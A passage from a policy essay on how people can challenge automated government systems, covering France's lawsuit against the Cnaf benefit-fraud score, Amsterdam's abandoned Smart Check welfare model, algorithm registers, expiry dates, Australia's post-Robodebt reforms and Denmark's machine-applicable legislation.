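A larger case now concerns the Cnaf, which runs French family benefits, housing aid and the minimum income benefit. Its machine-learned model scores more than 13 million households every month. In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the scoring, in La Quadrature du Net's *Application instituting proceedings* (2024). Ten more joined later, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, expected written arguments to close at the end of January 2026 and a hearing to follow in the spring. The court does not seem to have ruled yet.

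The Cnaf uses the model to find households that have probably been overpaid by at least 600 euros over six months. It trained the model on a representative sample of files, so the model did not learn only from people whom officials already suspected. Local offices get a list of high-scoring households, and those with the highest scores are the most likely to receive a home visit. In 2024, nearly 52 per cent of 91,000 home visits resulted from the model's scores.

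The claimants first argue that the score is a decision under Article 22, as in the SCHUFA case. The Cnaf replies that the score is not a decision, because an employee always has to start the check. In response, La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026) cites notes from the Cnaf's ethics committee, which record that officials check almost every household in the top 1 per cent of scores. With 13 million scores, that would be around 130,000 households.

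How much choice the employee has depends on the kind of check. When the Défenseur des droits inspected local offices, managers of home visits chose files from the list by their own criteria, while managers of paper checks had to work through nearly all of it. A paper check is therefore closer to fully automated, but a home visit affects people more. Article 22 would be easier for the claimants to use if one kind of check clearly met both conditions.

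They also argue that if the score significantly affects who gets checked, Article 22 applies. If it doesn't, they say, the Cnaf has no good reason to process so much personal data, and the law forbids unnecessary processing. This argument is not quite conclusive, because a score could raise one household's chance of a check from 1 to 3 per cent, which might matter little to that household and still help the Cnaf find many more overpayments. The argument is much stronger for households with the top 1 per cent of scores.

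The claimants' discrimination argument may matter more. Each characteristic in the model has an odds ratio, the number by which it multiplies the odds of a large overpayment. If a household's odds are 5 to 95, or a 5 per cent chance, a characteristic with an odds ratio of 2 raises them to 10 to 95, or about 9.5 per cent. The claimants argue that the Cnaf directly discriminates whenever a legally protected characteristic has an odds ratio above 1, because the characteristic makes a check more likely. The Cnaf says it needs the same information to calculate people's benefits. The claimants accept that use, since a child's disability may entitle a family to more money, but treating the disability as a reason for suspicion leaves the family worse off.

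They also allege indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Their main evidence is an internal Cnaf study of all claimants in 2024. It found that households on the minimum income benefit, housing aid or the allowance for disabled children, among others, were over-represented in the top 5 per cent of scores. The Cnaf disputes the study's reliability, partly because checks reach far fewer people than the top 5 per cent. In 2021 the model led to 254,158 checks, or about 1.9 per cent of households. The same groups are probably over-represented among the people actually checked, but the Cnaf could settle the matter by publishing figures on those people.

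An agency can lawfully treat people differently if it shows that doing so is a necessary and appropriate way to reach a legitimate aim. The ombudsman found that the benefit agencies had only roughly justified their targeting and had not adequately assessed its effects on claimants.

The Cnaf has meanwhile replaced the model with a new version, which it began using in January 2026. It published the new code on 15 January, five days before filing a brief that still defended secrecy. By April it had also published the older model's variables. The replacement could have left the court judging a system that no longer existed. But under French law the Conseil d'État can repeal a rule that has become unlawful by the date of its judgment, and the claimants have asked it to do so if their main request fails. They also want it to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. A referral could produce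 a ruling for all of Europe, but it would add more delay, during which the Cnaf could change the model again.

The Conseil d'État is willing to order changes to a whole system. Its *Public services* reports a case, also brought by several organisations, in which the court told the state to guarantee normal access to an online service that foreigners in France need for their paperwork. Nobody in that case disputed that people should be able to use the service, whereas the judges in the Cnaf case have to consider a method that works partly by treating some groups differently.

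### Error correction and test cases

Individual rights may lead an agency to correct errors one at a time without anyone having to defend the rule behind them. The cleaner's agency could explain every score within a week and restore payments promptly, but still keep the loose threshold that wrongly flags 4,000 people. Hundreds of Robodebt rulings similarly corrected individual debts without ending the scheme.

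However, some legal challenges have changed the rule for everybody, including those against SyRI and Idaho's formula, and the Federal Court case that helped to end income averaging in Australia. The people who brought these cases attacked the scheme itself or threatened it with a public judgment, rather than only asking for a human to review one file. They also had lawyers whom most benefit claimants could not afford. Giving more organisations the right to sue, and paying for some of the cases, might therefore do more to support political dispute than adding another right to an explanation.

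Courts struck down SyRI because it was too secret to check and Idaho's formula because it rested on bad data. A government can fix such faults and keep its aim. None of these rulings would stop an accurate, well-documented system that treated every group alike from using the loose threshold. The test cases therefore show that courts can correct more than individual errors, but not that they can make a government reconsider its aim.

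Famous victories may also make legal challenges look more promising than they are, since people hear less about the cases that claimants lost or couldn't afford to bring. Civio lost in the lower courts and waited seven years for its judgment, long enough for an agency to replace a model two or three times.

The French lawsuit has come closest to opening the policy's aim to dispute, even before a judgment. In its defence, the Cnaf told the court that its targeting tends "by construction" to concern poorer households more than richer ones, and that selecting people at random or by the largest sums would shift the burden of checks to others. This describes a political choice much more plainly than the agency's usual language about paying people what they are owed. Notes of a November 2025 meeting, published by Cnaf (2025), record a warning that the risk of lawsuits would make a debate about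 random checks hard to avoid. Members of parliament have also cited the case in an amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, that would require random selection unless there was a specific sign of fraud.

The Cnaf, France's family benefits fund, already selects some of its checks at random to test whether its score works. If it relied on random checks alone, its inspectors would find fewer overpayments per visit. They would visit fewer poorer families and many more better-off households that had done nothing wrong. The Conseil d'État can decide whether the present score is lawful, but it has no legal test for how many extra visits to better-off households are justified to reduce visits to poorer families.

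## Collective and political ways to challenge a system's goals

Unlike the Conseil d'État, a parliament can decide how inspectors should divide their visits between richer and poorer families. It can also scrap a system even if no court would find it unlawful. But it may never hear about a new target or threshold, because setting one usually needs no vote. Some governments have tried to open systems to collective dispute before agencies use them, while they are running, or after they have done harm.

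### Before an agency starts using a system

Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that American agencies often make policy when they buy machine-learning systems, but skip the procedures that policy normally requires. Suppose a federal benefit agency wanted a regulation saying that irregular working hours justify an investigation. It would generally have to publish a draft, let people comment and explain its final choice. US law exempts contracts from these steps, so if the agency instead bought a model with the same effect, it would mainly have to show that it ran a fair competition and got good value.

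Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to consult the public and experts whenever a system's design settles a question of policy. Consultation at this stage could change the system's goal cheaply, because nobody has yet signed a contract or retrained staff. But the agency decides whether to consult, unless a law or court requires it to, and either way it can reject what it hears. Few agencies consult in this way, so there is little evidence about the effects.

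Contracts can at least keep later disputes possible. *Algorithmic Government* (Henderson and Scrimgeour, 2026), a paper for a New Zealand think tank, recommends that governments secure the right to inspect a model and to move it to another supplier. With those rights, a parliament that voted for a new aim would not need the old supplier's cooperation. Without them, outsiders can struggle to get information. When Amnesty International asked the IT company NNIT about its contracts for Denmark's benefit fraud models, the company cited confidentiality, according to an account published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

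Since 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using new software that makes or supports decisions about people. The assessment is a questionnaire that produces a risk score and assigns the system to one of four levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision, and a system at the top level also needs approval from a cabinet committee. The department publishes the assessment results.

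The department fills in the form itself, and residents cannot demand an assessment or veto a system. The form asks why the department wants to automate, but nobody outside government has to approve the answer. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the points available for precautions gets a 15 per cent reduction in its risk score. This can lower a system's score from 54 per cent to below 50 per cent, where software may decide alone. Some of the points are for consulting outsiders, so a consultation could help to remove the official from the decision.

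Canadian departments had published only a few dozen assessments by 2025, while the country's public register lists about 400 uses of AI, according to Henderson and Scrimgeour. Many of those uses don't involve decisions about individuals, so the gap does not prove that departments broke the rules. But there seems to be no clear case of an assessment leading a department to change a system's aim.

Since 2016 about two dozen American cities and counties have passed surveillance-oversight laws, which give elected councils more power over police technology. Many of these laws are based on a model from the American Civil Liberties Union. Under a typical law, the police must describe a technology, publish rules for its use and get the council's approval at a public meeting before buying it. The council can refuse or set conditions. Residents can speak at the meeting but usually can't force a vote.

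Oakland's council used its powers to ban predictive policing in January 2021, rejecting the purpose of such software as well as particular products. Results elsewhere have been weaker. In *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability* (2019), a study of Seattle's law, Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft found notable cases in which city employees did not recognise that a technology relied on machine learning. Councillors can hardly debate a model's target if the staff who describe the system don't know that it has one. New York's 2020 law only requires the police to publish information, and gives the council no veto.

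In March 2024, San Francisco's voters let the police test new surveillance tools for up to a year before seeking approval. This weakened the elected board's control, but the public debated the change and voted for it, so it is hard to call the change a loss of political dispute.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam involved the people affected by its welfare model more than most governments do. The city began designing the machine-learning system, Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers were already sending suspicious welfare applications to investigators, who could ask for bank statements or visit people's homes. Investigators found nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a higher share of cases. It expected to save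 2.4 million euros a year and to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

Developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, including a person's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses. The city left out gender and nationality, and chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

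In late 2021 the developers presented the plan to the Participation Council, a city advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and interest-group representatives. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop. It objected to the use of variables such as year of birth and to the lack of democratic control, according to openresearch.amsterdam, a city research site. It also considered the system disproportionate, because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the city would process personal data about 1,600 applicants to find about 48 fraudulent applications.

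The city removed age and some other variables but continued with the scoring system. The recipients had changed the rule, but the city had not answered their main objection, that it should not be scoring applicants at all.

#### Choosing what counts as fair

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes tests that this investigative newsroom designed and the city ran on its own data. These are some of the results for the original model:

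| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the measures in the first three rows and Dutch applicants on the last, where flags against Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. If the true share of applications that need investigation differs between groups, narrowing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, so that each group would face needless investigations at the same rate.

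In a 2022 test on recent applications, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one to be wrongly flagged. The developers then retrained the model. Among past applications that had needed investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to the others. They did the reverse for applications that had not needed investigation. This almost removed the difference on the city's chosen measure. But the two groups then differed more in the share of flags that were mistaken, and the model became more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents.

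City councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot. The Pulitzer Center reports that Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt the city was informing councillors rather than asking them to decide.

#### The pilot and the decision to stop

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, investigations increased, and the model was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

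The city's research site gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to beat the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the test for bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports notes that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. It also suspects the threshold was too low. More than half of the training files were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Raising the threshold would have cut false positives, but the low threshold does not explain the new bias.

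Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to improve the model. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who was advising the city, recommended ending the pilot. Rutger Groot Wassink, the member of the city's executive responsible for social affairs, ended it in late November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April.

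The city describes citizen participation as crucial on its research site, but it carried on for 20 months after the Participation Council told it to stop. Groot Wassink later said that he would have found a heavily biased algorithm very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. A bad test result and a politician who expected to answer for it seem to have mattered more than the formal consultation.

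The city never settled the dispute about the system's aim. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. IJmker wanted the council to debate whether profiling was justified at all, and worried that colleagues would treat the matter as closed. Caseworkers resumed the screening, although the city's analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city promised a report on bias in human decisions, then postponed it several times.

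### Registers and outside audits

An algorithm register is a public list of the systems that agencies use, with entries written by the agencies themselves. Readers can't use the register to stop a system. At best, journalists, campaigners and opposition politicians learn from it what to ask about.

The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022, and NL Digital Government, an official information site, credits Amsterdam with inspiring it. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems at 70 central government organisations, some of them still experiments. Only about 5 per cent of the systems were in the register. Britain made entries in its own register mandatory for central government departments in February 2024, but a parliamentary committee found just 33 records in January 2025. More have appeared since. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*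 reports that the office of Australia's information commissioner checked the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so.

An entry can also be out of date or incomplete. The Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check, titled *Researchworthiness*, marks the system as out of use, but still lists the advantages that the city expected and includes a statement that the model can judge applications better than staff. It leaves out the pilot's results and the Participation Council's objection, so someone who relied on it would not learn why the city stopped using the system. Amsterdam's entry for a face-comparison system that the city uses and classes as "impactful" has an empty field for the impact assessment.

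Outside auditors can learn more if they have access to the system. The Netherlands Court of Audit chose nine government algorithms to examine in 2022, and only three met all its basic requirements. It could criticise the other six but had no power to switch them off. Its requirements cover areas such as responsibility, data, privacy and security, but not whether an algorithm's aim is good. Smart Check's developers used the court's framework.

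Rotterdam set up a standing panel of academic experts, the Algoritmeadviesraad, in 2022 to advise on algorithms. Such a panel may notice technical faults that people receiving benefits would miss, but experts have no special authority on which people the city should investigate.

The investigation of Amsterdam's Smart Check suggests how outsiders could examine a system without seeing anyone's personal file. The city released its code and documents as soon as Lighthouse Reports asked. It then ran the journalists' tests and returned only totals, which the journalists had to trust, and it could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The journalists could still publish how the model performed under definitions of fairness that the city had rejected, which gave critics a way to dispute the city's choice of definition.

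### Expiry dates

An expiry date in the law requires the government to ask for permission again to keep using a system, even if nobody starts a campaign.

Before the 2024 Olympics, France's parliament allowed the authorities to test machine-learned video analysis until 31 March 2025. The software looks for eight kinds of event in camera footage, such as abandoned objects and crowd surges. An evaluation committee reported uneven results, but parliament voted to extend the test in a law about transport security. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it was too remote from the subject of the original bill, and the government sought it again in another bill. The expiry date led to an evaluation and repeated debate, though the evaluation did not persuade most members of parliament to end the test.

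An expiry date can force a vote on a rule that leaders would rather leave alone. In April 2024, when an American foreign surveillance law was about to lapse, the House of Representatives voted on an amendment that would have required officials to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' messages. The amendment failed on a tie, 212 to 212.

Legislatures usually renew laws and agencies that are due to expire. Texas has regularly reviewed whether its agencies should expire since 1977. In more than 500 reviews, it has abolished only about 40 outright, although it has changed many others. Renewal is even more likely when an agency cannot operate without the AI system. A benefit agency that has dismissed its caseworkers can tell parliament that payments will stop if the law lapses. So an expiry date probably needs to be combined with a working alternative to the system and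 the random checks that would let members judge a different target.

### What Australia enacted after Robodebt

Governments can also change the rules after a scandal. In Australia, only the government can set up a royal commission, and the commission's recommendations are not binding. Two recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme directly concern automated decisions.

Under Recommendation 17.1, the government should consider a consistent legal framework for automation. People affected by a decision should have a clear path to review, and departments should explain on their websites, in plain language, how the automation works and let independent experts examine the business rules and algorithms. Under Recommendation 17.2, the government should consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their fairness. Regular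 audits could have caught Robodebt's error without a claimant having to sue. Neither recommendation would have required Parliament to vote on a system's aim.

In late 2023 the government accepted all the commission's recommendations, at least in principle, and said it would consider a legal framework and an audit body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. It consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) records more than 40 submissions and discussions with 46 stakeholders. In August 2025 the department was still saying it would use this feedback. In July 2026 the government assigned the attorney-general to develop a framework.

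By early December 2026, Australia had enacted neither the general framework nor the monitoring body, but it had passed some narrower measures. The law that replaced the old appeals tribunal also restored the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that monitors the system for reviewing government decisions. From 10 December 2026, a separate privacy law requires organisations, including federal agencies, to disclose certain uses of automated decisions in their privacy policies. These disclosures will tell people what kinds of decisions software makes, but they will not give experts access to the algorithms.

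Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September to implement both recommendations. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill would require transparency, human oversight and a right to review across federal government. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), which tracks the bill, records no vote on it. Chaney writes in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) that more than 80 per cent of the people she surveyed were uncomfortable with automated government decisions about them. But the survey covered about 760 people in her electorate, so most Australians could not take part.

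#### Two disputes in 2026

While the framework was pending, Australians began arguing about another automated tool. From November 2025, software was used to decide how much support older people would receive at home, based on answers collected by human assessors. The minister responsible, Sam Rae, said it contained no artificial intelligence, so it presumably runs on fixed rules. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that an official told senators the law did not permit staff to override its result. According to Aged Care Guide, the government had not trialled the algorithm before introducing it, or consulted providers or consumer advocates before removing the override.

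More than 1,000 people asked for a review. The ombudsman opened an investigation, and in July 2026 the Liberals, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock passed a bill through the Senate to restore human judgement. Brown reports in *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* that the government had the votes to block the bill in the lower house, but that Rae conceded that staff could review decisions in some circumstances. Chaney objects that the change covers only "clearly incorrect" results, and only in aged care.

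Political pressure changed the rule about eight months after the tool was introduced, which was quick compared with Robodebt. The people affected could describe an obvious fault, which was that a trained assessor could see a mistake but not correct it, and the opposition had enough senators to make the government respond. The tool and the stated goal of distributing funding more equitably both stayed in place.

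Parliament also argued about automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. A government bill allowed computers to make "evaluative determinations", decisions that involve discretion or judgement. Santow and Sacher (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, urged parliament to specify which decisions are safe to automate and to add effective oversight and review. Parliament passed the bill in August. abilityNEWS's *The end of the NDIS* reports that most of the government's 63 amendments dealt with fraud, and that Pocock still considered the automation provisions unacceptable.

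The government secured the opposition's support partly by agreeing to fix an unrelated tax problem. Members could raise automation, but they had to vote on it together with expected savings of 37.8 billion Australian dollars over four years. Opponents will have another chance, because the government must still work out how to measure eligibility. Access arrangements will not change before January 2028, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *The NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026*.

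### Laws written so that machines can apply them

Danish policy focuses on how laws are written rather than on the software that applies them. In January 2018 the parties in parliament agreed that new legislation should be "digital-ready", and since July 2018 ministries have had to assess their bills against seven principles. These favour simple rules, shared definitions and criteria that software can apply. A unit at the Agency for Digitisation screens drafts before public consultation.

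Suppose a law gives people a hardship payment "where refusing it would be unreasonable". A digital-ready version might give the payment to any household whose rent exceeds 40 per cent of its registered income. Because the calculation would be in the bill, members of parliament could argue about the 40 per cent, and claimants could check the calculation themselves. Australia's government, by contrast, kept income averaging out of its Cabinet proposal. Denmark's approach can therefore move a value choice from an agency's technical staff to parliament.

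But the formula can leave out people whose circumstances are not in any register. If the cleaner spends a third of their wages on a parent's care, a caseworker could consider that under the vague rule, but the formula would ignore it. Members may never discuss such people if the ministry has already removed the discretionary clause from the draft.

The evidence on whether this narrows parliament's choices is thin. The principles accept that some cases need professional judgement, so a ministry can keep a vague rule if it has a good reason. Ursula Plesner and Lise Justesen argue in *The Double Darkness of Digitalization* (2022) that the policy reshapes the conditions for automation largely out of public view. Their argument supports the worry about early drafts, but it does not show that members considered fewer options. Researchers could test this by comparing early drafts with the final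 bills, before and after July 2018, and counting the discretionary clauses that disappeared, but no such study appears to exist.

### Rival models and systems designed for dispute

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt has proposed requiring governments and companies to explore different ways of modelling the same person or event. In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (2019), she calls this "agonistic machine learning". Agonism, which Mouffe also defends, is the idea that conflict between adversaries is healthy for democracy. A government that publishes only one model makes its view of the problem look like the only one, while rival models would show that there are alternatives.

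For example, a benefit agency could add a pensioner, and a model that looks for underpayments, to the earlier comparison between a single claimant and a family with a high rent:

| | Chance of overpayment | Money it could expect to recover | Chance of underpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single claimant | 60% | $600 | 5% |
| Family with a high rent | 10% | $800 | 15% |
| Pensioner | 2% | $20 | 40% |

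A different claimant comes first in each column. A parliamentary committee could use this table to ask why the agency starts with the single claimant, even if no member understood the models' code. However, whoever commissioned the models could steer the debate, as with any simulation of alternative goals.

No government seems to routinely require rival models. Researchers came close when they simulated different targets for American tax audits, but only after the tax agency had used one target for years.

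*Contestable AI by Design* (2022), by Kars Alfrink and colleagues in Delft, draws on Hildebrandt's idea and other research to offer a framework for keeping a system open to dispute throughout its life. The framework includes explanations, requests for human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. It also covers developers' practices, including debate during design with the people affected and third-party oversight afterwards. The cleaner could request a review to correct an address, while a claimants' union could use the tools for outsiders to show that the threshold harms people with irregular hours.

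Alfrink and colleagues explored the framework in *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023). They made a film about imaginary camera cars that residents could challenge, and interviewed 17 Amsterdam civil servants about it. The interviews raised practical problems, such as how to connect residents' objections to the city's democratic institutions. Because the cars were fictional, the study could not show whether residents would object or whether the city would change anything. Several governments use parts of the framework, such as human review, but there is no clear case of a government adopting and evaluating all of it.

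### Cost, capture and consultation without effect

All this takes time and money. Amsterdam estimated that Smart Check cost about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The projected savings of 2.4 million euros a year would have covered the cost, consultation included, in about three months, but they never materialized. IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the city could have hired people to talk to residents instead. A full public process for every piece of software would be wasteful. San Diego's surveillance law covered hundreds of tools that the city already owned, and the council loosened it in 2024. Governments could reserve the most demanding procedures for systems that affect whom they investigate, pay or punish, and for changes to those systems' targets.

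Organised groups may also take over a consultation. A software supplier can pay someone to answer every consultation, which a cleaner can't afford to do. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined comments on 40 US federal rules. Businesses submitted more than half of the comments and public interest groups about 6 per cent, and agencies tended to shift their rules towards what business wanted.

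Bodies that represent claimants have interests too. De Koning thought the Participation Council would never have accepted Smart Check, because its members felt too strongly about the benefit system. The council's fifteen members also cannot speak for all of the city's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients, let alone its taxpayers. These are good reasons to leave the final decision to elected councillors, but they don't justify ignoring people who know what an investigation is like.

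A citizens' jury is harder for a lobby to dominate because organisers recruit its members to resemble the population. In 2019, two British juries of 18 people each heard evidence about whether AI should be more accurate or easier to explain. They preferred accuracy in medical cases, but gave explanations at least as much weight in recruitment and criminal justice. This suggests that ordinary people can weigh such choices case by case, though no agency had promised to follow the juries' answers.

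Consultation that changes nothing may be the most serious of these problems, because it lets a government claim public involvement while keeping its plans. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020), the Dutch government introduced SyRI, a fraud detection system, despite objections from official bodies, and gave way only after campaigners went to court. New York City appointed a task force in 2018 to recommend rules for its automated systems, but members complained that the city would not give them a list of the systems it used.

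Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, after an evaluation found that it was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Nothing suggests that the city was punishing the council for opposing Smart Check. A year later the city created a replacement under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). The city's executive appoints the new council's members and chair, and former members of the old council cannot join. The new council can advise on plans and projects without being asked. When the executive asks for advice, it must expressly consider any that arrives within six weeks, or ten with an extension, but it may ignore late advice.

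These rules do not refer disagreements to the elected city council. A simple addition would require a council vote whenever the claimants' body advises against a system and the executive wants to continue. Under such a rule, Amsterdam's councillors would have debated Smart Check in 2022, a year before they learned it existed.
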